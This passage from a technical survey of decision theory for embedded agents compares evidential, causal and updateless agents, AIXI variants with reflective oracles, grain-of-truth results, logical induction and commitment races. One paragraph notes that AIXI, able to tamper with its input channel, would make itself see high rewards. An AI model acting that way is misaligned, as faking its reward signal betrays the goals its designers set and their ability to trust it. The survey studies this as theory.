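At the start, a policy-evidential agent evaluates the plan of looking and then taking one box by conditioning on the whole plan, which raises its probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99. An action-evidential agent conditions only on looking, which is no evidence about whether the box is full, so its probability stays at 0.5.

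Both evidential agents nevertheless take one box without looking, because if either looked, it would abandon its plan to take one box. A causal agent is indifferent about whether to look and takes both boxes.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two evidential agents with a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem. Before an agent knows whether it will meet a kitten, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Paying the doctor lowers its utility by 4, while illness lowers it by 10. An action-evidential agent goes to the doctor, because it will treat its refusal to pet a kitten as evidence of health only once it meets one. A policy-evidential agent already treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence of health, so it skips the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet a kitten, which Everitt and colleagues consider the winning behaviour.

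### Why conditioning on a policy is not yet updateless

A policy-evidential agent evaluates policies, but it is still updateful because its formula conditions on h as well as on the remaining policy. In the game with the coloured lights, an agent that has seen red assigns probability zero to green, so the bonus in that branch adds nothing to the value of any plan it considers. It calculates −2 for pressing the button and 0 for not pressing it, so it leaves the button alone, as an action-evidential or causal agent would.

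The problem of looking into the box shows the same difference. UDT1.1 values the plan of looking and then one-boxing at $990,000 in advance, and it follows that plan even after seeing the contents. Looking therefore doesn't change its expected reward. Everitt and colleagues regard being indifferent about looking and then one-boxing as the winning response, but none of their three agents achieves it.

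An agent could deceive itself if it tried to implement UDT1.1 by calculating the policy-evidential value once, before the first step, and then following the best plan without reconsidering it. Suppose rain has a probability of ½, and the agent gives itself a 1% chance of singing if it rains and a 99% chance of staying silent if it doesn't. The histories consistent with the plan "sing if it rains, stay silent otherwise" have a total probability of 0.005 with rain and 0.495 without. Conditional on the plan, the probability of rain is therefore 0.005/0.5 = 1%.

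The agent could seem to prevent rain by planning to do something improbable if it rains. Everitt and colleagues raise this worry and answer that an agent reconsidering the plan in the rain would usually prefer another action. This answer doesn't apply to an agent that never reconsiders its plans.

UDT1.1 avoids the trick because the policy in P(z | π) is an input to the environment. If the weather ignores the agent, rain has a probability of ½ under every policy. Everitt and colleagues' formula instead treats a policy as an event, the set of histories in which the agent's actions match it. Conditioning on that event favours branches containing actions that the agent already expected to take. MacDermott and colleagues' updateless version of EDT can also avoid the trick, because it conditions on a separate variable for the agent's decision rule, and that variable need not be correlated with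 the weather.

### AIXI and UDT1.1 compared

Soares and Fallenstein identify policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two main advances beyond the standard decision rules. AIXI already has the benefits of policy selection within its own hypothesis class. It does not need logical counterfactuals there, because an ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. UDT1.1 needs both because its world programs can contain copies and predictors of the agent.

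| | AIXI | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Computable ordinary environments, with shorter programs weighted more heavily | World programs that the designer chooses, which may call or predict the agent |
| Utility | Sum of the rewards in the agent's percepts | Any function of the programs' execution histories |
| Updating | Eliminates programs that contradict the history | Keeps the prior weights and selects a response for each input |
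| Self-model | None; actions are an outside input to each environment | Uses its own source code to work out what depends on its policy |
| Computability | Not computable | Depends on the world programs and the "mathematical intuition" M |

The rows for hypotheses and updating are connected. AIXI can safely discard programs because, in an ordinary environment, nothing it does after h can affect its reward in a world that h has ruled out. If AIXI had policy-dependent hypotheses but kept its rule for updating, it would reproduce the failure in the game with the lights. Making it updateless without adding such hypotheses would change its behaviour only in histories it never reaches.

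AIXI and UDT1.1 also differ, independently of this, in their utility functions. According to *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not parts of the world it never observes. If it could tamper with its input channel, it would make itself see high rewards instead of bringing about the events the rewards were supposed to track. A UDT1.1 agent can have preferences about unobserved parts of an execution history. Those preferences need not reward false percepts, but the designer has to specify them in terms of programs.

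AIXI also has no beliefs about what it will do. Wyeth (2025) explains in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that AIXI predicts percepts but treats its actions as a separate input. It plans its future actions assuming that it will carry them out. The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe do assign probabilities to their own actions, but their causal graphs still leave out the logical connection between an agent and an opponent that runs the same source code. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues considered a decision theory for agents that are fully part of their environment an open problem, because no one had yet explicitly formalised TDT and UDT.

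Neither column of the table gives a procedure that a computer could run in general. In 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses would eventually settle on the right action, although nobody could tell when they had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI by default is not even limit-computable. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, closer and closer estimates of their values never determine which to choose.

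Accepting a slightly worse action does not make AIXI computable either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for some choice of universal machine and some margin ε, every policy within ε of the optimum is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. UDT1.1 has no comparable general result, because its definition leaves M open. For a small problem with known consequences, such as the game with the lights, a program can list the four policies and pick the best. When M requires a halting oracle, as in Slepnev's 2011 agent, no program can make the choice.

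## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions. It considers only computable environments but is not computable, so its hypotheses generally exclude worlds that contain a second AIXI. Since 2015, researchers have built variants of AIXI that can model agents as powerful as themselves, and some also predict their own actions. Some variants can cooperate with their copies, as TDT agents do, but they still update on what they observe.

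### The grain of truth

Suppose an agent's beliefs ξ are a weighted average of hypotheses, and one of them is the true environment μ, with a weight w above zero. Then for every history z,

ξ(z) ≥ w · μ(z)

The agent's probability for a history never falls below a fixed fraction w of the true probability, however long the history, where w is the agent's prior weight on μ. Suppose the agent loses log2(1/p) points whenever an event to which it gave probability p occurs. Its expected total loss over its whole life is then at most log2(1/w) points more than that of an agent that knew μ from the start, or 10 points more if w is 1/1024. Because this excess is finite, the agent's predictions must approach the true probabilities.

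In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each playing optimally according to its own beliefs. If every player gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually follow, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth", their play converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

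Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their class of policies contains the policy that never defects first and, for each time t, the policy that cooperates until t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. An agent that expects its opponent to follow one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class.

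Adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class breaks this property. After both players have defected, an agent that suspects its opponent is playing tit for tat may want to cooperate once to restart cooperation, but no policy in the enlarged class does this.

Adding the missing policy does not solve the problem. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, if agent 2 adds agent 1's best policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, so its own best policy may change too, and the new policy may be missing from agent 1's hypotheses. To avoid this, a hypothesis class must already contain the best policies for agents whose beliefs range over that class. AIXI's class does not, because the best policy for a mixture of all computable environments is not computable. When two AIXI agents meet, neither is guaranteed to learn to predict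 the other.

### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

Agents cannot solve the problem by simulating each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1 simulates player 2, who simulates player 1, neither simulation ever finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to stop this regress. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, like a halting oracle, but it answers questions about programs that can toss coins and may consult the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program T outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given fraction p.

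Let P(1) and P(0) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 when it runs with the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows two rules for every query:

- If P(1) > p, it answers yes.
- If P(0) > 1 − p, it answers no.

When neither condition holds, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5, but neither condition holds for values in between.

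The freedom to choose at random prevents a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program L that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that L outputs 0 with probability q and 1 with probability 1 − q:

1. If q is below ½, L outputs 1 with probability above ½. The first rule then requires the oracle always to answer yes, which contradicts q being below ½.
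2. If q is above ½, L outputs 0 with probability above ½. The second rule then requires the oracle always to answer no, which is also a contradiction.
3. If q is exactly ½, neither rule applies, so the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. Similarly, if both players in matching pennies use the oracle to choose their moves, each shows heads with probability ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If player 2 were more likely to show heads, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would then always show tails, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a preference for tails, and it applies to player 1 as well.

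Leike and colleagues constructed a limit-computable reflective oracle, whereas the first proof that reflective oracles exist did not construct one. At stage k, their algorithm assigns approximate answers to the first k queries. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether any answer already breaks a rule. If it cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it revises earlier ones. Each stage has finitely many options, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of answers never fails. The algorithm therefore revises each stage only finitely often.

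A limit-computable oracle cannot decide for every program whether it halts. If it could, a program like L could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about that program in finite time, instead of asking for it. The program would then do the opposite with certainty, so no answer would satisfy the rules.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device in 2015 to define a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. If a program has some probability of running forever instead of producing a percept, the oracle assigns that probability to the possible percepts.

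*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that the mixture of all these environments belongs to the same class, and that a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy for the mixture. Suppose the agent must choose between actions a and b. Let V(a) and V(b) be the best expected future rewards after each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

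½ + ½ · [V(a) − V(b)]

and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. If a is better, the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If b is better, the oracle answers no and the agent takes b. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

Exact ties are one reason AIXI is not limit-computable. The reflective agent is limit-computable if it uses Leike and colleagues' oracle, so one can stop an approximation at any time and get a preliminary answer, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They add that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own program.

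The enlarged class contains environments with other Bayesian agents of the same kind, so each agent's prior assigns positive probability to the others' actual behavior (a "grain of truth"). When the agents know the game and one another's policies, they can all play optimally at once. Their policies remain optimal even in histories that never occur.

Agents that must learn the game may do badly, even with a grain of truth. Two Bayesian agents could play matching pennies forever without reaching an equilibrium if each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its present policy. For example, one might follow a fixed sequence while the other always shows the same side.

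Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent explores by drawing an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acting optimally for that environment for a while, and then drawing again. If every agent uses the method in a computable multi-agent environment, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply approaches one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis, gives the proofs for several agents. The agents generally do not learn what would happen in histories they never visit, so they may still respond badly there.

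The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game they are repeating. They solve it by proving that such players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if their beliefs range over all strategies that a program with the oracle can compute. The result covers equilibria that require random play, although Bayesian reasoning itself does not require players to randomise. They also extend reflective oracles from two output symbols to any finite number and construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

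All players must use the same oracle. In a game with several equilibria, different oracles can select different ones, and the two rules do not favour the best one.

A grain of truth is also not enough to make an agent cooperate with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In Wyeth and colleagues' setting, the oracle lets each player predict its copy correctly, but each player treats the others' strategies as independent of its own, so it does not take its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. With Leike and colleagues' payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives each 0.25, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Like a CDT agent, each player therefore gains 0.25 by defecting, whatever it expects its copy to do.

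### Joint beliefs about actions and percepts

The most direct way to make an agent's action count as evidence is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Let ξ now be this joint prior. After a history h and an action a, the agent predicts the next percept x with probability

ξ(x | h, a) = ξ(hax) / ξ(ha)

Some variants of AIXI use hypotheses that predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so when the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of sequential action-evidential decision theory.

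Suppose the agent faces its copy in the dilemma above and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the agent cooperates with probability 0.9 and its copy cooperates. Under the second, the agent cooperates with probability 0.1 and its copy defects. Conditioning on cooperation raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and conditioning on defection lowers it to 0.1:

EU(cooperate) = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

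EU(defect) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325

The agent cooperates. If it left both hypotheses at ½, as AIXI would, cooperation would be worth 0.375 and defection 0.625.

Researchers usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, because none of its hypotheses can generate its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove this using an environment that gives a reward equal to the agent's last action, which is 0 or 1. Building on a 2011 result about sequence prediction, they showed that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint prior never reliably learns this rule. Again and again, it assigns the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than one. AIXI's prior learns the rule because it takes the actions as given and assigns this environment a positive weight.

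This proves that the joint prior lacks a guarantee that AIXI's prior has, but not that joint AIXI fails. The counterexample is a sequence that an adversary would choose and that no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself.

Solomonoff's prior assigns some probability to the sequence ending, so its probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if these probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the prior learns any computable deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness but leave the question open.

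### Choosing an action while predicting later ones

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines joint beliefs with a reflective oracle. The agent, which Wyeth calls self-reflective AIXI, has a prior ξ over the action and percept sequences that programs with the oracle can generate. It chooses

a_t = argmax_a E_ξ[Σ_{i ≥ t} γ_i · r_i | h, a]

where γ_i is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. A program with the oracle can carry out this rule, so the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses. It therefore has a grain of truth about its actions as well as its percepts.

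The formula maximises over the present action only, and the agent predicts its later actions, whereas AIXI plans them. Predicting them is useful when the agent may lose control of itself. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI could learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

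The disadvantage is that the agent may wrongly distrust itself. In a problem called "sink or swim", an agent can jump into the water and swim safely to a better island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, drowning −9 and staying put 0. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose to sink, jumping is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it stays and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI avoids this mistake by planning to jump and then swim.

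Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep following this rule. According to a correction added to the post, the theorem is broken because the agent can undervalue actions it does not normally take. There is therefore still no proof that self-reflective AIXI matches AIXI, even when nothing interferes with its actions.

Wyeth also leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. The prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent can always condition on an unlikely action. But when it does, it may assume that something has gone wrong, like the agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits.

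Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, a prior that treats the policy and the environment as independent gives every history the same probability as the joint prior, up to a constant factor. An agent therefore does not need a joint prior to learn from its own actions, and with enough experience it can overcome either starting assumption. The factor can still determine a single choice, such as whether to cooperate with a copy the agent has never met.

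### Embedded best responses and similar agents

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google develop a similar theory for groups of agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which combines the agent's own policy with an environment that may contain other agents. An embedded best response maximises expected reward under beliefs about the whole universe, whereas an ordinary best response uses beliefs about the environment alone. Considering an action can therefore change what an embedded agent expects others to do.

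The theory relies on similarities between agents, such as two AI systems that come from the same base model or two agents that independently arrive at the same solution to a problem. An agent that notices the similarity can use its own decision as evidence about the other's, so it cooperates with an identical copy. Unlike FairBot, it does not need to read the other agent's source code.

A preference for simple hypotheses makes an agent expect similarities between its own policy and those of other agents. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing the policies of two agents then takes about 2,000 bits if the policies are unrelated, but little more than 1,000 if the agents share one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

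The proof shows only that the policy and the environment are not independent, which does not guarantee that the agent will cooperate. In the dilemma above, cooperation is better only if the agent assigns a probability above 2/3 to the other agent making the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given the true similarities. Agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, but they reach embedded equilibria only under additional conditions. An agent can correctly predict everything it observes and still be wrong about how others would have acted if it had chosen differently.

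Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth by constructing the Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method that covers all computable universes. It can also make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor. They prove that such an inductor exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

### How far these agents are from UDT

Self-reflective AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues can give the same answer as UDT1.1 in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, but they differ from UDT1.1 when the agent has observed something.

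| Agent | Hypotheses can include agents like itself | Its choice can count as evidence about a copy | Updates on observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | Yes |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded Bayesian agents with the Reflective Universal Inductor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UDT1.1 | Yes, if the designer includes them | Yes, through M | No |

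In the policy-dependent game with the red and green lights, the bonus on green depends on what the agent would do on red. A program with a reflective oracle can act as the predictor by querying the oracle about the agent's policy, so self-reflective AIXI can model the game. But after seeing red, it does not press the button, just as AIXI would not, whereas UDT1.1 does. Before the light came on, self-reflective AIXI would have given up as much as 4 units of reward to commit itself to pressing on either colour.

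Conditioning on its own action can also mislead the agent. In XOR blackmail, a self-predicting agent that trusts the predictor would pay, like an EDT agent, but a UDT1.1 agent would refuse.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model that comes closer to UDT1.1 in this respect. A designer selects a whole program, and the universe then computes it and may alter it. In the notation used here, the designer picks

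p* = argmax_p Σ_z P(z | p) · U(z)

where p ranges over the available programs. This has the same form as UDT1.1's rule, with a program in place of a policy. Since the designer judges each program before it runs, the choice takes account of predictors that read its code. It can also take account of the program's length and speed, which a policy does not specify.

But the designer makes this choice from outside the universe and must already know the consequences of each program. The formula does not specify how the program should reason once it is running. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

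A designer may also have good reason to want an agent that updates. Suppose she knows that the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed heads. If she builds an updateless agent whose prior gives tails a probability of ½, the agent will pay $100 for a benefit in a world she knows is not real. Experience will not correct this, because the agent never revises its prior. She could avoid the loss by building her knowledge into the prior, or by letting the agent update until it knows as much as she does before it fixes a policy.

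## Uncertainty about logic and the choice of a prior

A designer who lets an agent update before it fixes a policy has to decide when the updating should stop. This is harder when the agent learns by computing as well as by observing. As Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its decision. A real agent can't, so it keeps learning mathematical facts as it runs. It can lose dynamic consistency if it updates on these facts, but otherwise it acts on the beliefs it had before it had done much thinking.

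### A coin made from a digit of π

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces its coin with the parity of the millionth digit of π. It demands $100 if the digit is even and may award $10,000 if the digit is odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* credits Dai with a version in which the agent must choose its decision algorithm before it can compute the digit, but will be able to compute it when the predictor demands the money.

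When this agent chooses its algorithm, it gives each parity a probability of ½, so paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, as with an ordinary coin. It should therefore write an algorithm that pays even if it later has a proof that the digit is even. An agent that updated on the proof would refuse.

Now suppose the agent can compute the digit before it chooses its algorithm, and finds that it is even. Paying is then worth −$100, so the agent chooses an algorithm that refuses. The right policy seems to depend on whether the agent computed the digit before or after fixing the policy. Unlike the result of a physical coin toss, a digit of π has no moment before which nobody could know it.

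A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether an agent should still pay if the predictor replaces the digit with the number 0. An agent ignorant enough to think that 0 might be odd would pay, but it could hardly work out what the predictor would do. The prior therefore has to include some mathematical facts.

The problem also may not make sense. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to determine what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that no correct verification could have had that result. If the agent never checks, the predictor can instead consider what the agent would do if somebody told it that the digit was even. The question also has an answer if the agent's verification might malfunction, but then the agent has to doubt its own reasoning. *The many counterfactuals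 of counterfactual mugging* suggests asking instead how the predictor came to choose this number, which is an ordinary fact about the world. The probabilities then depend on what other numbers the predictor might have used, and they need not be equal.

### Logical induction

To run UDT on such problems, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory doesn't allow them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ.

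Garrabrant and colleagues replace the laws of probability with a weaker requirement, which they state in terms of a market:

1. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. The price is its probability for φ, and a share of φ pays $1 if φ is true.
2. A slow deductive process, such as a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, publishes more proven statements over time.
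3. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a rule that takes the day and the prices and gives the number of shares to trade in each sentence.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible profits grow without limit.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if its calculations on day n take no more steps than some fixed power of n.

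Many sentences will never have a proof or a disproof, so traders may hold shares that never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a trade must stay within the trader's budget in every "propositionally consistent world". Such a world is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects the meanings of words like "not" and "and". In each one, exactly one of φ and "not φ" pays $1, so their prices should sum to 1 even if neither is provable.

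For example, suppose the reasoner prices both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at $0.60. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. At most one of the claims is true, so the trader owes at most $1 and gains at least $0.20. If the reasoner kept making this mistake about new programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn that such claims exclude each other, even when it has not had time to run the programs.

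A logical inductor learns statistical patterns in the same way. If it kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at $0.30 for ever larger n, a trader could sell a share each time and gain about $0.20 on average. If no efficient method predicts those digits, the price approaches $0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion. They also prove that any logical inductor becomes logically consistent in the limit, forms accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

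None of these results gives a date by which the reasoner will be right. The criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so a trader may make a large finite profit, and the reasoner may make any finite number of mistakes. The reasoner's prices on a particular day can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently. They stress that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

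### Running UDT on a logical inductor

The obvious way to turn an inductor into an agent is to have it take the action whose expected utility, conditional on taking it, is highest at today's prices. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that this agent can fail the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader owns most of the wealth in the market and bets that taking the $10 bill would yield nothing. The bet is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent takes the $5. The agent takes the $5 because the trader's bets set the price. The trader therefore loses nothing and can repeat the bet the next day.

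One fix is to make the agent explore by occasionally acting at random, so that it learns what the $10 bill is worth. But, as with the would-be security guard, exploration misleads the agent when a predictor rewards it for its usual behaviour, in this case for being likely to take the $5. A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its forecast is the same whether or not the agent explores. Taking the $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent ends up taking it almost every time and losing the predictor's larger reward.

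Garrabrant's second obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging that avoids impossible digits. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a far more powerful predictor does not yet know it. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if b were 0. Taking the $5 only when b is 0 has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50, compared with $10 for always taking the $10. But an agent that updates on b always takes the $10, because it gains nothing from the reward if b is 0, and if b is 1 it can no longer affect what it would do if b were 0.

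Garrabrant compares this with poker and with keeping secrets. A person who has no secret may still act as if she might have one, even though this does her some social harm, so that when she does have one, her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

UDT would solve the problem by returning to the prior over b. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its prices do not change from day to day by Bayesian updating. Garrabrant hoped to supply one with *Universal Inductors*, which start without any theorems and condition on each theorem as it is published. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that this makes an agent updateless about which logical theory is true, but not about the results of its computations.

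Demski proposed a cruder method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy, and then runs the inductor to the later stage n. A policy here is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action:

π_n = argmax_π E_f(n)[U | the agent uses π]

action = π_n(P_n)

If the digit of π is too hard to compute by stage f(n), the early prices give each parity a probability of about ½, and the agent chooses a policy of paying. It keeps to that policy when it learns the digit at stage n. In Newcomb's problem, the agent also takes one box when the predictor runs the same kind of inductor for less time than the agent does. An agent that used only stage n could calculate the forecast and would take both boxes. But at a sufficiently early stage f(n), the agent does not yet know the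 forecast, and the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose at that stage. In XOR blackmail, the agent refuses to pay because, according to the early prices, paying would not change the probability of disaster.

Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it works only if f is well chosen and offers no guidance on how to choose it. If f grows quickly, the agent may already know the digit at the early stage, but if f grows slowly, the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. The agent also can't reconsider its policy as it thinks longer, unless the policy provides for that. In the discussion of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Richard Ngo later asked whether the agent could decide at stage f(f(n)) how to use stage f(n). This only moves the choice to a stage at which the agent knows even less.

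The method fails on Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Demski sketches a proof by adapting the earlier one for Troll Bridge. If a proof that crossing leads to an explosion had been found by a late enough stage f(n), the prices at that stage would make crossing look worse than staying. The agent would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

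From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief. A slower f only delays this result. Demski had not checked the proof in detail.

### How early to fix the prior

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski wrote that an agent should decide at the earliest stage where it can do so sensibly, but admitted he could not say what "sensibly" should mean. Martín Soto, who worked with him on logical updatelessness, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no general answer exists. He describes a trade-off between the benefits of learning a fact and the strategic benefits of not letting an agent's actions depend on it.

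Knowing the trillionth digit of π might help an agent in many situations, but acting on that knowledge prevents the agent from cooperating with the version of itself that would exist if the digit were different. Usually the agent can't foresee exactly when the digit will be useful. If it could, it could get both benefits, for example by planning to compute the digit only if a quiz-show host asked for it.

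Soto thinks bargaining raises the same problem far more often than muggings do. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or yield. Suppose each gets 2 if both yield and −10 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who waits to see the other's move and then responds as well as possible will yield to an aggressive opponent, so an opponent who knows this will be aggressive. A player may therefore prefer to commit to aggression before thinking about what the other will do. If it believes the other will yield in response with probability 0.9, committing has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, more than the 2 it would get if both yielded. But if both players start with this belief, both commit and each gets −10.

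In a commitment race, each player maximises expected utility under its prior, as UDT recommends, but the prior is poor because the player stopped thinking too early. Thinking longer might have corrected the prior, but it might also have revealed that the other player had already committed.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted, so learning something cannot harm them unless another agent punishes them for having learned it. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but he thought it still has to use its prior to decide whether its actions should depend on what it learns. Two agents with different priors may decide this differently and end up in conflict. Yudkowsky's argument is enough if the prior is good, because a policy that uses information well will look best in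 advance. The argument doesn't help an agent whose prior omits the considerations that would have made it wait for more information.

Another participant in the discussion proposed updating on all computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, and it still cooperates in ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. It refuses to pay when the coin is a digit of π, but the participant thought such cases were rare enough to accept the loss. Soto doubted that computations can always be separated from observations, and pointed out that other agents might still gain by committing early. The proposal looks reasonable for an agent that mostly faces physical coin flips, but it gives up the attempt to treat logical uncertainty like other uncertainty.

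"Open-minded updatelessness" addresses possibilities the agent had never thought of when it formed its prior. When the agent becomes aware of one, it revises the prior to include it and chooses its policy again, while remaining updateless about the possibilities it already understood. Soto considers this a study of which partial commitments are safest and does not think it removes the trade-off, since an opponent may exploit an agent that is known to reconsider. A defender replied that if the agent is aware of a specific danger of this kind and thinks it likely enough, open-minded updatelessness can recommend a firm commitment. If the agent knows of no such danger, a belief that reconsidering will be harmful seems arbitrary. This answers the charge that the rule is self-defeating, but the agent still has to judge the danger by its beliefs at the time.

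Soto compares a completely updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on one estimate of the odds, but he does not conclude that agents should always update. He notes that agents who do may lose their resources to others who exploit them. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) suggest that a better prior would make the agent behave as if it had updated whenever doing so was harmless. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails.

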